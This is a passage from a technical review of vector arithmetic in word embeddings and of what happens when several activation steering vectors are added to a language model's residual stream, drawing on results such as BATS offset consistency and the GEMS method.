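| Mismatched, same type of relation | .147 / .501 | .120 / .500 | .260 / .501 | .093 / .500 |
| Mismatched, different type | .175 / .500 | .173 / .500 | .223 / .500 | .134 / .500 |
| Random starting words | .090 / .500 | .075 / .500 | .204 / .499 | .069 / .500 |

Offsets for inflections agree well. Shuffling removes more than 60% of their concentration, and the cosine between two true offsets is higher than the cosine between two shuffled ones 85% of the time. The offset from "follow" to "followed" therefore resembles the offset from "jump" to "jumped" more closely than the general direction from infinitives to past tenses would explain.

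Encyclopedic relations, which include the famous example of capitals, have a concentration of .198 with the correct pairs and, by contrast, .170 after shuffling, so most of the agreement comes from where the two classes of words lie. Mismatched categories reach .260, so their offsets are more parallel than those of the real relations. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched classes lie further apart, which narrows the angles between offsets. Concentration falls to zero only when both words of each pair are random.

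The consistency score for encyclopedic relations, .559, is only slightly above chance. Derivations have more consistent offsets, even though word2vec did better on encyclopedic relations in the standard test. Fournier and colleagues think some embeddings probably score higher on encyclopedic relations in that test because each class of words, such as countries or capitals, clusters in its own region.

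Some lexicographic relations could never have done well. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, note that the relation between opposites is symmetric. A single offset for it would have to equal both possible − impossible and impossible − possible, so it must be zero. The same holds for exact synonyms, and BATS includes both relations.

All six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues tested scored above .5 on every type of relation, although GPT-2's token vectors scored only .513 on encyclopedic relations and .508 on lexicographic ones. Numberbatch, which uses outside knowledge about word meanings as well as text, had the most consistent offsets. It scored .924 on inflections, compared with .851 for word2vec, but its accuracy on inflections in the standard analogy test was only about half of word2vec's.

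### The average of unrelated offsets

Averaging many offsets gives a better estimate of their shared direction if they have one. If they don't, the average still has a direction, and the offsets will appear to agree with it.

Suppose that N offsets of length 1 are all perpendicular to one another. Their sum has length √N. Each offset has a dot product of 1 with the sum, all of it from its own contribution, so its cosine with the average direction is 1/√N. For 50 offsets that is .14, and for 10 it is .32. A small set of examples therefore looks more consistent than a large one even when there is nothing in it. Fournier and colleagues give the general formula for the average cosine between the offsets and their mean direction:

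√(1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × OCS)

With the concentration scores above, this cosine comes to about .46 for the correct encyclopedic pairs, only slightly higher than the .43 for the shuffled ones. Shuffling also leaves the plain average of the offsets unchanged, because the same words go into it. This matters for steering vectors made by averaging.

Leaving each pair out of the average it is compared with corrects for the 1/√N effect. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, do this for 46 image models and for changes such as two objects becoming three, or a clean thing becoming dirty. They look for a consistent direction within one kind of image, such as handwritten digits or raised fingers, then check whether it carries over to another kind. For the change from two to three, they found a direction better than their random baseline in every combination of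 model and kind of image, but it carried over in only 46.9% of cases. For dry to wet, they found such a direction in 97.8% of combinations, and it carried over in 18.3% of cases.

The baseline used pairs drawn at random from all the images rather than pairs shuffled between the same two classes, so the high scores within one kind of image may reflect concentration rather than consistency. The drop in scores from one kind of image to another doesn't depend on that distinction, and it suggests that a direction measured on narrow examples may not generalise.

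### Ten offsets for one prefix

Scores averaged over whole categories can hide how erratic single offsets are. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using offsets from ten other verbs that take the prefix "re-".

| Pair that supplies the offset | Word returned | Its cosine with the sum | Cosine for "remarry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| acquire : reacquire | fiancée | .54 | below .51 |
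| tell : retell | betrothed | .51 | .49 |
| engage : reengage | eloped | .52 | .51 |
| appear : reappear | marries | .65 | .55 |
| establish : reestablish | marries | .58 | .52 |
| invest : reinvest | marries | .59 | .57 |
| adjust : readjust | marrying | .59 | .55 |
| arrange : rearrange | marrying | .52 | .43 |
| discover : rediscover | marrying | .54 | .49 |
| apply : reapply | remarry | .53 | .53 |

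Only one of the ten offsets works. Every row tests the same step, from "marry" to "remarry", so the differences must come from the offsets. All nine wrong answers are near neighbours of "marry". Six are other forms of the verb and three are words about weddings. Some margins are tiny, such as .52 against .51 for "eloped", which helps explain why accuracy improves so much when a test accepts any of the top few words.

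This is only one verb, and it is harder than most. Drozd and colleagues, using the offset method with a different kind of embedding, got 26% of all the BATS "re-" questions right. The table doesn't contradict the consistency score of .679 for derivations, because offsets can be more parallel than shuffled ones and still be far too irregular to pick out a single word.

Rogers and colleagues doubt that better training text would fix this. "Remarry" should appear near "again" more often than "marry" does, but there is no reason for the increase to be the same for every verb that takes "re-". Words also have meanings that their partners lack. "Queen" is also the name of a rock band, so the offset from "king" to "queen" includes some association with music.

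They add that vector addition ignores order. The sum (remarry − marry) + write makes sense as a question whose answer is "rewrite", while (write − marry) + remarry makes no sense as a question. Both sums give the same vector, so the result doesn't show which word is the starting point and which two supply the relation.

### Finding the answer without an offset

Drozd and colleagues asked whether a better search could recover relations that the offset method misses. Their method, LRCos, looks for the word that belongs with "woman", "sister" and "wife" and is closest to "king", rather than the word that is to "king" as "woman" is to "man".

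The first half is a job for logistic regression, a standard method for learning to separate two groups. Its positive examples are the end words of the known pairs. Its negative examples are the starting words and an equal number of random words. For each candidate x, LRCos then computes

score(x) = P(x belongs to the target class) × cos(x, b)

and returns the word with the highest score. The BATS results with skip-gram vectors were:

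| Method | Inflections | Derivations | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset from one pair | 61.0% | 11.2% | 26.5% | 9.1% |
| Average offset | 69.8% | 15.2% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| LRCos | 87.2% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 15.4% |

LRCos learns from 48 pairs at a time, so the fair comparison is with the average offset, which uses the same 48. The largest gain is on derivations, where accuracy triples. A suffix such as "-ness" gives the classifier a clear class of words to learn. Synonyms don't form a class, which is probably why lexicographic relations gained so little.

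The method also works without input exclusion, probably because b resembles the other starting words, which the classifier is trained to reject. On GloVe vectors, Rogers and colleagues measured 44.3% accuracy with exclusion and 44.7% without it, while the offset method fell from 26.1% to 6.0%.

Drozd and colleagues rightly conclude that an embedding may contain a relation that the offset method fails to detect. But LRCos doesn't find a relation between individual words either. Its classifier learns what capitals have in common, but not which capital belongs to France. LRCos chooses that capital by its closeness to "France", and Rogers and colleagues found that the method depends heavily on closeness. With GloVe, its accuracy rose from 1.8% for the most distant pairs to 88.5% for pairs with a cosine between .8 and .9. Its mistakes fit this explanation. When the correct answer was "happens",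 it returned "realizes", which has the right ending but is the wrong verb. Drozd and colleagues also tried training a classifier on the offsets themselves, without success.

So an embedding can contain the information needed to answer a question without having a constant offset for the relation. The same is true inside language models. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject, such as Miles Davis, to a fact about it, such as the trumpet. They compared two approximations:

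constant offset: o ≈ s + c

affine map: o ≈ Ws + c

Here s is the subject's activation in a middle layer, o is the late activation from which the model predicts its answer, and c is a fixed vector. The matrix W lets the change depend on the subject. Hernandez and colleagues estimated W from eight examples per relation by measuring how small changes in s alter o. In GPT-J, an open language model, the affine map gave the model's own answer more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations. The constant offset did worse on every type of relation. For some relations, such as the chief executive of a company, even the affine map matched the model's answers poorly, although the test used only facts the model got right.

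*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, 2026) found the same unevenness in a newer model, Olmo-3-7B. The affine map almost never matches the model's answer for a person's father but nearly always does for a country's capital. Rohweder then ranked possible answers using only the subject's activation, with no information about the relation. Across 28 relations, the affine map tended to succeed more often when this ranking placed the model's answer higher (a correlation of .74). The ranking resembles Linzen's ONLY-B baseline in that much of what looks like knowledge of a relation is already in the subject's representation.

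### What survived the criticism

*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* reports that offsets for the same relation are closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than offsets between unmatched words. The 2013 claim that all pairs with the same relation differ by the same offset is false. Offsets agree strongly for inflections, moderately for derivations, and slightly for facts and word meanings.

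This weak parallelism is also related to how people judge analogies. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 390 people for 4,048 analogies, some completed by people and others by language models. Raters preferred analogies with more parallel offsets in GloVe, although the correlation was only .19. Closeness to b didn't explain the preference. When a model's answers were closer to b than people's answers were, the model's advantage in the ratings shrank slightly. Overall, though, closeness to b predicted the words people and models produced better than parallelism did.

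Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with the internal activations of four language models. These activations predicted the ratings less well than GloVe did, and the best model had a standardised effect of .094, compared with .193 for GloVe. Good analogies from a language model are therefore not evidence that the model has parallel offsets in its activations.

Offsets inside a model may disagree partly because they contain information unrelated to the relation, such as spelling. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama-2-7b by passing its activations through the weights of 80 attention heads that copy the meanings of words. This raised accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing from 47% with the raw activations to 80%. The search for each answer covered only the words in that task's data set, which is much easier than searching a full vocabulary. On tasks such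 as turning "look" into "looking", wrong answers were often one of the input words.

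## Where vector arithmetic does work

Offsets for the same relation are more similar than chance would predict, although word vectors aren't trained to make them so. Word2vec and GloVe learn only from which words appear near each other, so the similarity must come from those co-occurrence counts. Several proposed explanations of how this happens also imply conditions under which adding offsets should fail.

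### Words as bundles of attributes

The explanation starts from how often two words appear together compared with chance:

M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))

Here P(i, j) is the probability of finding words i and j within a few words of each other, and P(i) and P(j) are their separate probabilities. The logarithm of M is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Levy and Goldberg showed that word2vec in effect fits its dot products to the PMI, minus a constant.

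Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not. In their model, M is a product with one factor per attribute, and each factor depends only on the two words' values for that attribute. Suppose that the factor for royalty is 1.5 if the words match and 0.5 if they differ, and that the factors for gender are 1.2 and 0.8. Four words then have these made-up values with the neighbour "princess":

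| Word | M with "princess" | Natural logarithm of M |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 | 0.18 |
| queen | 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 | 0.59 |
| man | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | −0.92 |
| woman | 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 | −0.51 |

Going from the male word to the female one multiplies M by 1.5 in both pairs, but M rises by 0.6 from king to queen and only 0.2 from man to woman. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the values in the last column rise by 0.41 in both pairs. The change in the logarithm is different for other neighbours, but it is always the same for both pairs. If a word's vector lists its logarithms for every neighbour, queen − king equals woman − man exactly.

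Real word vectors compress this long list into a few hundred coordinates. Korchinski and colleagues prove that the equality still holds after this compression, and in their simulations accuracy reaches 100% once the vectors have as many coordinates as there are attributes. Their formula for accuracy allows any word in the vocabulary to be the answer, including the input words. Vectors that compress M without the logarithm do worse. They give good analogies only if the attributes are weak and similar in strength and the vectors have few coordinates. Additional coordinates encode products of attributes, such as royal times female, which no sum of separate offsets can reproduce. The logarithm also gave better scores on the Google test set when the vectors were built from Wikipedia text.

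The model assumes a word for every combination of attributes, which no language has. Korchinski and colleagues therefore simulated 12 attributes, kept a random 15% of the 4,096 possible words and added noise to the counts. The analogies still worked very well. They also deleted the counts for the pairs that make up a relation, such as king with queen and man with woman. This barely lowered accuracy, either in the model or on Wikipedia, because a word's vector depends on its counts with the whole vocabulary and removing one count hardly changes it.

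Words with several meanings don't fit the model well, and neither do attributes that form a hierarchy. Breed, for example, is an attribute of dogs but not of currencies. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) studies hierarchies. It assumes that words appear together more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, and finds this pattern in real co-occurrence counts.

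### Independence as the condition for adding

The famous analogy can be rearranged so that it starts from "man":

king − man + woman = man + (king − man) + (woman − man)

The analogy king − man + woman ≈ queen can be rewritten as man + (king − man) + (woman − man) ≈ queen. This form adds two offsets, one for royalty and one for gender, to "man", a word that is neither royal nor female. The simulated tests by Korchinski and colleagues have the same form. The sum gives the right word because each attribute has the same effect on the surrounding words whether or not the other is present.

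Suppose instead that "queen" appears near "princess" 1.3 times as often as its two attributes predict. M rises from 1.8 to 2.34, and its logarithm from 0.59 to 0.85. The step from king to queen is now 0.67, while the step from man to woman is still 0.41. The logarithm turns the extra factor into an extra term, but that term comes from the combination of royal and female, so neither offset contains it.

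Attributes don't seem to need to be fully independent, since *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) states the condition as only weak correlation between them. But traits with separate names may still be more than weakly correlated. For example, cautious replies contain caveats, which make them longer, so caution and concision probably affect each other's wording.

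A parallelogram among four vectors isn't proof of independence either. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) considers four items that differ in two yes-or-no features. In the smallest space from which a linear readout can recover both features exactly, the four vectors must form a parallelogram, regardless of word counts. The paper attributes the inexact analogies in trained embeddings to word counts instead.

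### The paraphrase explanation and its test

Earlier theories also started from word counts. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, related the distance between two word vectors to an adjusted form of PMI. Analogies were more accurate for relations whose adjusted PMI varied less across word pairs (a correlation of −.70). Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, objected that equal distances are not enough, because opposite sides of a quadrilateral can have the same length without being parallel.

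Allen and Hospedales based their own explanation on paraphrase. A word paraphrases a set of words if the same neighbours appear around it as around all the words of the set together. "King" roughly paraphrases "man" and "royal", so the vectors for "man" and "royal" should add up to roughly the vector for "king". In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022), the reason comes down to an identity for two words a and b and a neighbour c:

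PMI({a, b}, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + dependence term

The left side describes the neighbours of a and b when they appear together, and the first two terms on the right describe the neighbours of each word separately. Allen and Hospedales prove that the dependence errors vanish only if a and b are independent, both overall and in the presence of each possible neighbour.

For an analogy to hold, the theory requires {king, woman} to paraphrase {queen, man}. The dependence errors of the two pairs have opposite signs, so they cancel if the words in one pair are about as dependent on each other as the words in the other. A plain sum such as man + royal has no second pair to cancel its error. By this reasoning, a correct analogy is weaker evidence that plain addition works than it seems, because the subtraction may have removed an error that a plain sum would keep.

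Fournier and Dunbar tested the theory in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, using 100 million characters of Wikipedia text. Only 16% of the word pairs that the theory requires for the BATS questions, such as king and woman, appeared within five words of each other. Word2vec vectors trained on the same text, with the same window, still performed as expected on BATS. Allen and Hospedales had assumed a text large enough for every such pair to appear, but vector arithmetic evidently works without that condition.

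For each pair that did appear together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked other word pairs by how well they paraphrased it. With 10,000 words, there are up to 100 million pairs to rank. The correct pair's average rank was in the millions for almost every relation, when it should have been near the top if paraphrase explained the analogies. The dependence errors didn't cancel either. Their sum was at least three times the paraphrase error in every category, though these sizes are rough because the counts are so sparse.

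This test doesn't undermine the attribute model, which uses only how often each word appears with the rest of the vocabulary and doesn't require "king" and "woman" to appear together. The attribute model is therefore the better explanation of the two, although real offsets are far less parallel than it predicts.

### Choosing a subspace in a language model

Inside a language model, vector arithmetic can work much better in part of the activation space than in the whole. Feucht and colleagues raised accuracy on capital-city analogies in Llama-2-7b from 47% to 80% by filtering the activations through what they call concept heads, which are attention heads that copy the meaning of earlier words.

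An attention head multiplies what it reads by a value matrix V and then by an output matrix O. The product OV therefore determines what the head can add to the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues add up these products for the 80 strongest concept heads, across layers:

L = Σ O_h V_h

The method multiplies every word's activation by L before doing the usual arithmetic. L retains something of all 4,096 dimensions, so it isn't strictly a projection. But keeping only its 256 strongest directions didn't make the results worse, so in practice it selects a much smaller subspace.

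The search doesn't exclude the input words, which makes the 80% more impressive than a normal analogy score. But the Google set has only 23 pairs of common capitals, so there are only 46 words to choose from. Feucht and colleagues also put each word in a suitable context, such as "She travelled to Athens". Without context, accuracy on currencies was much lower, perhaps because a word like "real" isn't obviously a currency on its own.

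No single subspace suited all relations. A second matrix, built from heads that copy exact tokens, worked better for spelling changes such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked in both subspaces, but plural verbs worked only in this token subspace. As a control, Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of all the model's attention heads. The sum did worse than the matrices from selected heads for most relations, so the choice of heads matters. The exceptions were adverbs, comparatives and superlatives. Some relations, such as the one between a national park and its state, failed in every version.

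Whole sentences can give much more regular offsets than words do. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that a model represents a sentence as a sum of parts, each of which ties a word to a role. Changing "the doctor will see the patient" to "the lawyer will see the patient" changes one part, so subtracting one sentence's vector from the other leaves only the difference between doctor and lawyer in the role of subject. That difference should be the same whatever the verb and object are. In ModernBERT, a model that produces sentence vectors, offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine of .89, compared with about .17 for word2vec offsets of the same relation.

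Zhang and McCoy also trained small networks to copy or reverse sequences of six tokens, and tested analogies that replaced up to three tokens at once. The nearest sequence was the correct one 99.2% of the time, with the input sequences allowed as answers. This is direct evidence that several changes can add up correctly. But the sequences were random, so the changes were independent, and each affected a different position, whereas two personality traits have to be expressed through the same words in a reply.

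In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) computed sums such as king − man + woman from the activations of four language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Instead of searching for the word nearest to each sum, they had a separate model, trained to describe activations in words, write a short text about it. Across 30,176 analogies from the Google set, 80–87% of the descriptions included the right answer, and the descriptions almost never included the subtracted word.

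Near neighbours don't seem to explain this result. Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked separately at the analogies in which a description of b alone never included the answer, a control much like Linzen's ONLY-B baseline. Descriptions of the full sum still included the answer 77–82% of the time. But this scoring is more lenient than a nearest-word search, because one description can include several words and any mention counts. In 45–78% of cases, the description also included b. A language model writes the descriptions, and it may solve part of the analogy while interpreting the vector.

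### Parallelograms in psychology

Psychologists proposed the parallelogram model of analogy 40 years before word2vec. In 1973, Rumelhart and Abrahamson placed animal names in a low-dimensional space based on similarity and found that people's analogies roughly followed the offsets between them. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths found less support for the model in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy* (2017), where they asked people how similar the relations in two word pairs were. Parallel offsets predicted the ratings well for relations such as farmer : tractor, but not at all for pairs of similar or contrasting words.

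Some of the judgments can't fit any vector model of this kind, because the cosine between two offsets doesn't depend on their order, but people's ratings did. They rated angry : smile followed by exhausted : run 4.76 out of 7 on average, but only 2.36 when the order was reversed. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first pair brings a particular relation to mind, which people then look for in the second.

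Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, collected people's own answers to 846 analogies and compared the offset method with a rule that ranks words only by closeness to b. When the two methods ranked an answer differently, the closeness rule ranked it higher 53.9% of the time with word2vec vectors and 56.8% with GloVe. These are small majorities, but the offset method should have done better than the simpler rule if people were following offsets.

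Liu and colleagues asked whether the parallelogram was a bad theory of analogy or people were bad at producing analogies. They gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had people rate the answers. Answers from five of the six models got higher average ratings than people's answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The advantage came from the weaker answers that people sometimes gave, and it disappeared when only the most common answers were compared. Even then, the answer with the more parallel offset tended to get the higher rating.

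Closeness to b still gave people's answers a better average rank than the offset method did, although a few very bad misses distort that average. Half of the offset method's average rank came from 1% of people's answers. The offset method's top 32 words included more of people's answers than the 32 words closest to b did.

Liu and colleagues then trained a transformation of the GloVe vectors to make offsets more parallel, without using the word pairs from the test. The method's first choice matched 9.8% of people's answers, up from 4.8%, and its correlation with the ratings rose from .16 to .24. These results support the parallelogram as a partial account of which analogies people find good, but offer much less support for it as an account of how people or models produce them.

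### From a chosen subspace to the whole stream

For some relations, adding an offset gives the right result within a subspace. Adding a steering vector is harder to get right because h + αv changes the whole residual stream. The matrix L discards whatever the concept heads don't copy, but the model's later layers read the steering vector unfiltered, including any information about spelling, length or topic that it picked up from its examples.

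The subspace also has to suit the relation, as the contrast between capitals and spelling shows. Vector arithmetic could work for two traits in different subspaces, and the traits could still interfere when a developer adds both vectors to the full stream. Filtering the vectors first might help, but Feucht and colleagues only looked up the word nearest to each filtered sum and never added the sum back into the model to see what it would write.

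## What a sum of steering vectors does inside a network

When a developer adds two steering vectors to the residual stream, the activations at that point shift by the vectors' sum. The angle between the vectors determines how long the sum is and how far it moves the activations along each vector. The effect on the model's behaviour is harder to predict, because the remaining layers don't respond in proportion to the shift.

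### How hard the sum pushes along each vector

Take two steering vectors v₁ and v₂, both of length 1, and add them at the same strength α. If the cosine between them is c, the push along v₁ is

(αv₁ + αv₂) · v₁ = α(1 + c)

and the push along v₂ is the same. Perpendicular vectors each keep their full push of α. Real steering vectors can be far from perpendicular. For conversational tones at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.45 between the concise and expert vectors and 0.46 between the casual and empathetic ones. Adding concise and expert therefore gives a push of only 0.55α along each vector, while adding casual and empathetic gives 1.46α.

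A developer who knows c can correct for it by dividing both strengths by 1 + c, which raises them to 1.82α for concise and expert. With unequal strengths, the push along v₁ is α₁ + cα₂. At a cosine of −0.45, the sum pushes backwards along v₁ once α₂ is more than 2.2 times α₁. Vectors can be this unequal without rescaling, since trait vectors in the same model differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at one layer.

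The effects of overlapping vectors can still add. Suppose that a concision score rises in proportion to the push along the concise vector. The concise vector alone raises the score by α, the expert vector alone lowers it by 0.45α, and both together raise it by 0.55α, which is the sum. A developer can discover the expert vector's effect on concision without combining the vectors, by scoring each one on both traits. Interference, where one vector changes another's effect, arises only when the response is nonlinear.

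Some overlap is harmless in ordinary text but not under steering. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines the effective interference between two features as the average of

(d_i · d_j) × z_i × z_j

where d_i and d_j are the features' directions and z_i and z_j are how strongly each is active. If two features are never active together, this average is zero no matter how much their directions overlap. Steering removes that protection because the developer switches on both at every token. With a cosine of −0.45, features that are both active at strength 1 in one token out of a hundred have an effective interference of −0.0045. Steering with both vectors at strength 1 raises its size a hundredfold, to −0.45.

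### The length of the sum

The same two vectors have a sum of length

α√(2 + 2c)

This comes to 1.05α for concise and expert, and 1.71α for casual and empathetic. For k perpendicular vectors, the length is α√k, or 1.73α for three vectors and 3.16α for ten. The sum still has a component of α along each vector, but its angle to each one grows as k increases. If a developer limits the total length to α, the component along each vector falls to α/√k, which is 0.45α for five vectors.

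An analogy test ignores the length of a sum, and a transformer partly does too because of its normalisation steps. Vu and Nguyen, in *Angular Steering*, include these steps, written Norm, in the formula for a layer:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h″ = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales the stream to a standard size, so doubling the stream's length without changing its direction leaves the next block's input unchanged. But the stream itself keeps its length, because the block adds its output to h rather than to the rescaled copy.

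Rescaling shrinks everything else in the stream. Suppose h has length r and the steering sum has length L at right angles to it. After rescaling, the original content keeps a fraction r/√(r² + L²) of its size. This is 0.89 if the sum is half as long as h, 0.71 if they are equally long, and 0.32 if the sum is three times as long. The effect of a very long steering vector therefore comes mostly from shrinking the information about the prompt.

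Adding a steering vector also shrinks the others' share of what the next block reads. A single vector that is as long as the stream and perpendicular to it accounts for 0.71 of the length that the next block reads. Adding a second vector of the same length, perpendicular to both, reduces this to 0.58, a loss of about 18%. If both vectors are half as long, the loss is about 9%, so weaker vectors reduce each other's share less.

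The longer stream also affects later layers. Each block reads an input of standard size, so it should add back an output of roughly the usual size. If the stream is three times its normal length, that output changes the stream's direction only about a third as much. Later layers may therefore be less able to undo a large push.

Such a stream is also unlike anything the network handled in training, so the network never learned to produce sensible text from it. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) compares the lengths of activations across 5,918 question-and-answer pairs. In the later layers of its four main models, the standard deviation was at most 8.5% of the average length. At 8.5%, a stream 50% longer than average is about six standard deviations above the average.

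Restoring the original length does not necessarily make steering safe. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested rescaling with single vectors in seven models, on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Simple classifiers could detect these concepts from an activation's direction about as well as from the whole activation, but its length alone was almost useless. Rescaling the steered stream to its original length made little difference compared with plain addition. One would expect this if the next block discards the length.

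In a further test, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every activation to a fixed cosine with the concept vector. At a cosine of 0.7, letting the stream's length grow by 20% reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, by a factor of about 1.8. Scores on the steered behaviour changed by no more than 2.5 percentage points. They suggest that a strong concept leaves too little room for other information when the total length can't change. That may be right, but the next block receives the same direction either way, so the benefit must come from how the longer stream combines with later additions. They also found that length varies much more in Gemma models than in Llama or Qwen models, so a safe length for one model may not suit another.

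### Curvature in the later layers

Let f be any score for the model's behaviour, treated as a function of the activation h. Write a = α₁v₁ and b = α₂v₂ for the two vectors at their chosen strengths. For small changes,

f(h + a) ≈ f(h) + g · a + ½ aᵀHa

where g contains the first derivatives of f, or its slope in each coordinate. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how each slope changes as the activation moves. The same formula applies to b and to a + b. Subtracting the two separate effects from the joint effect leaves

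joint effect − (effect of a + effect of b) ≈ aᵀHb

This term measures how much the slope along a changes after the activation has moved by b, so it directly measures interference. If the network responds linearly, H is zero and the effects add regardless of the angle between the vectors.

Perpendicular vectors can still interact, because additivity requires aᵀHb = 0, not a · b = 0. For example, suppose the score is f = (x + y)²/2 and we start from zero. The vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1) are perpendicular. Each alone raises the score by 0.5, but together they raise it by 2, which is 1 more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra 1 equals aᵀHb, since all four entries of H are 1. The vectors interact because f depends on x + y, much as a unit in a later layer may respond to a mixture of two directions.

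With f = (x² + y²)/2 instead, the same two vectors add perfectly. The term is zero for every pair of perpendicular vectors only when H is a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the score curves equally in all directions. There is no reason to expect a transformer to meet this condition.

The interaction term contains the product α₁α₂, so halving both strengths cuts it to a quarter, while the direct effects fall by only about half. This is a good reason to use small strengths when combining vectors. The number of pairs also grows quickly: two vectors form one pair, three form three, and five form ten. H depends on the activation, so two vectors may interfere on one prompt but not on another, or may reinforce each other early in a reply and interfere later.

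The formula is an approximation and may be inaccurate for strong vectors. It misses the crowding caused by Norm in the example above, where h is perpendicular to both vectors, because the second-order term is zero and the loss comes from higher-order terms. Large vectors may therefore fail to add even when aᵀHb is small at the starting point.

Measuring each vector precisely on its own can't determine what their sum does either. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) describes a response as a sum of individual effects plus a term for each pair. It shows that taking more first derivatives can't reveal an effect that comes only from the pair, so an experimenter has to intervene on both components in the same run or measure the curvature directly.

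### Collapse with three vectors

In *GEMS*, Deng (2026) attributes the collapse of combined steering to drift in the size of the residual stream and to interference between directions. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-4B, which has 32 layers, and vectors for empathy, accountability and minimalism. Each vector is the average activation on a short statement of the trait minus the average activation on a neutral prompt, a chief executive's memo about closing a project. Deng added all three vectors to the attention output at 12 consecutive layers.

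Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 15 without steering to 22 at a strength of 0.05, 100 at 0.1, 9,091 at 0.2 and more than 80,000 at 0.3. The increase was far from proportional, since quadrupling the strength from 0.05 to 0.2 made perplexity about 400 times higher.

To study the drift in size, Deng measured the stream's length at every layer while steering with a strength of 0.5. The stream was 3.4 times its normal length at layer 18 but only 1.09 times by the last layer. The model's most likely next token had a probability of 43% without steering and 11% with it.

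The vectors can't account for most of this growth. Each has length 1 by definition, so adding three at strength 0.5 can lengthen the stream by at most 1.5 per layer, or 18 over 12 layers. By layer 20 the stream was about 48 longer than normal. The rest presumably came from the layers' response to unfamiliar input.

Deng's evidence that the directions interfere is the cosine similarity between the final activation and each of the three vectors. It was 0.64 to 0.66 when each vector was added alone, and 0.38 to 0.43 when all three were added together. The vectors overlap heavily, with cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 between them at the layers measured. According to Deng, their shared part builds up in the sum while their distinctive parts get lost.

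This explains how the traits could become indistinguishable. With a cosine of 0.8 between every pair, the shared direction accounts for 87% of each vector's squared length, and the remaining parts cancel in an equal sum. It doesn't explain why the final activation matched all three vectors less well, because the sum of three such vectors has a cosine of 0.93 with each of them and should by itself have improved the match. The later layers probably weakened the match, since perplexity at this strength was above 120,000.

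Some of the overlap may also come from how Deng made the vectors. Each is a trait activation minus the same neutral activation. Even if all these activations were equally long and perpendicular to one another, this subtraction would give any two of the vectors a cosine of 0.5. The trait statements are also all written in an abstract, solemn style, unlike the memo, so the shared part may represent that style more than apologies or brevity.

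GEMS is Deng's proposed remedy. It makes the vectors perpendicular to the current attention output and to one another, then replaces that output with a mixture of the same length:

new output = ‖o‖ × (w₀u + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + w₃e₃)

Here o is the attention output, u is its direction, and e₁ to e₃ are the perpendicular versions of the vectors. The squares of the four weights add up to 1, so the attention output keeps its length. The method does not change the MLP output, and it steers most strongly in the middle layers. With trait weights of 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, it rotates the attention output by at most 8.6 degrees.

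Deng tested whether steering damaged the model's ability to solve 50 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K test set:

| Version | Vectors made perpendicular | Length preserved | Where the change is made | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | – | 46 |
| Full GEMS | Yes | Yes | Attention output | 49 |
| Overlapping vectors | No | Yes | Attention output | 46 |
| Equal weight in all 12 layers | Yes | Yes | Attention output | 48 |
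| Change to whole layer | Yes | Yes | Whole layer output | 2 |
| Plain addition | No | No | Attention output | 2 |

The difference between 49 and 46 is three problems, too few to show that GEMS improves performance in mathematics. The failures are more informative. Changing the whole layer's output led to collapse even though the vectors were perpendicular and the length was preserved, so even together these conditions don't prevent collapse. Deng attributes the collapse to damaged factual knowledge in the MLP. A simpler possibility is that the change is much larger, because the same weights now turn the entire residual stream, not just what attention adds to it.

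Leaving the vectors overlapping did not lower accuracy relative to the unsteered model, but it made the output drift into abstract prose, and the separate traits became hard to tell apart. Overlap therefore seems to have less effect on whether the model still works than on which traits appear.

Deng calls preserving the length a prerequisite, but no version in the table removes only that constraint. Plain addition also drops the perpendicular vectors and the weighting across layers. Aparin and Gaintseva's results give further reason for doubt, although they steered with one vector at one layer, where changes in length had less chance to accumulate. *GEMS* shows that three vectors can be present without ruining the model, since perplexity rose by only 2.2%, from 14.82 to 15.15. The method also left traces of the intended traits, since for five of the six vectors tested across two scenarios,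 the vector's characteristic words became more likely on 70–88% of prompts, compared with an average of 48% for random vectors.

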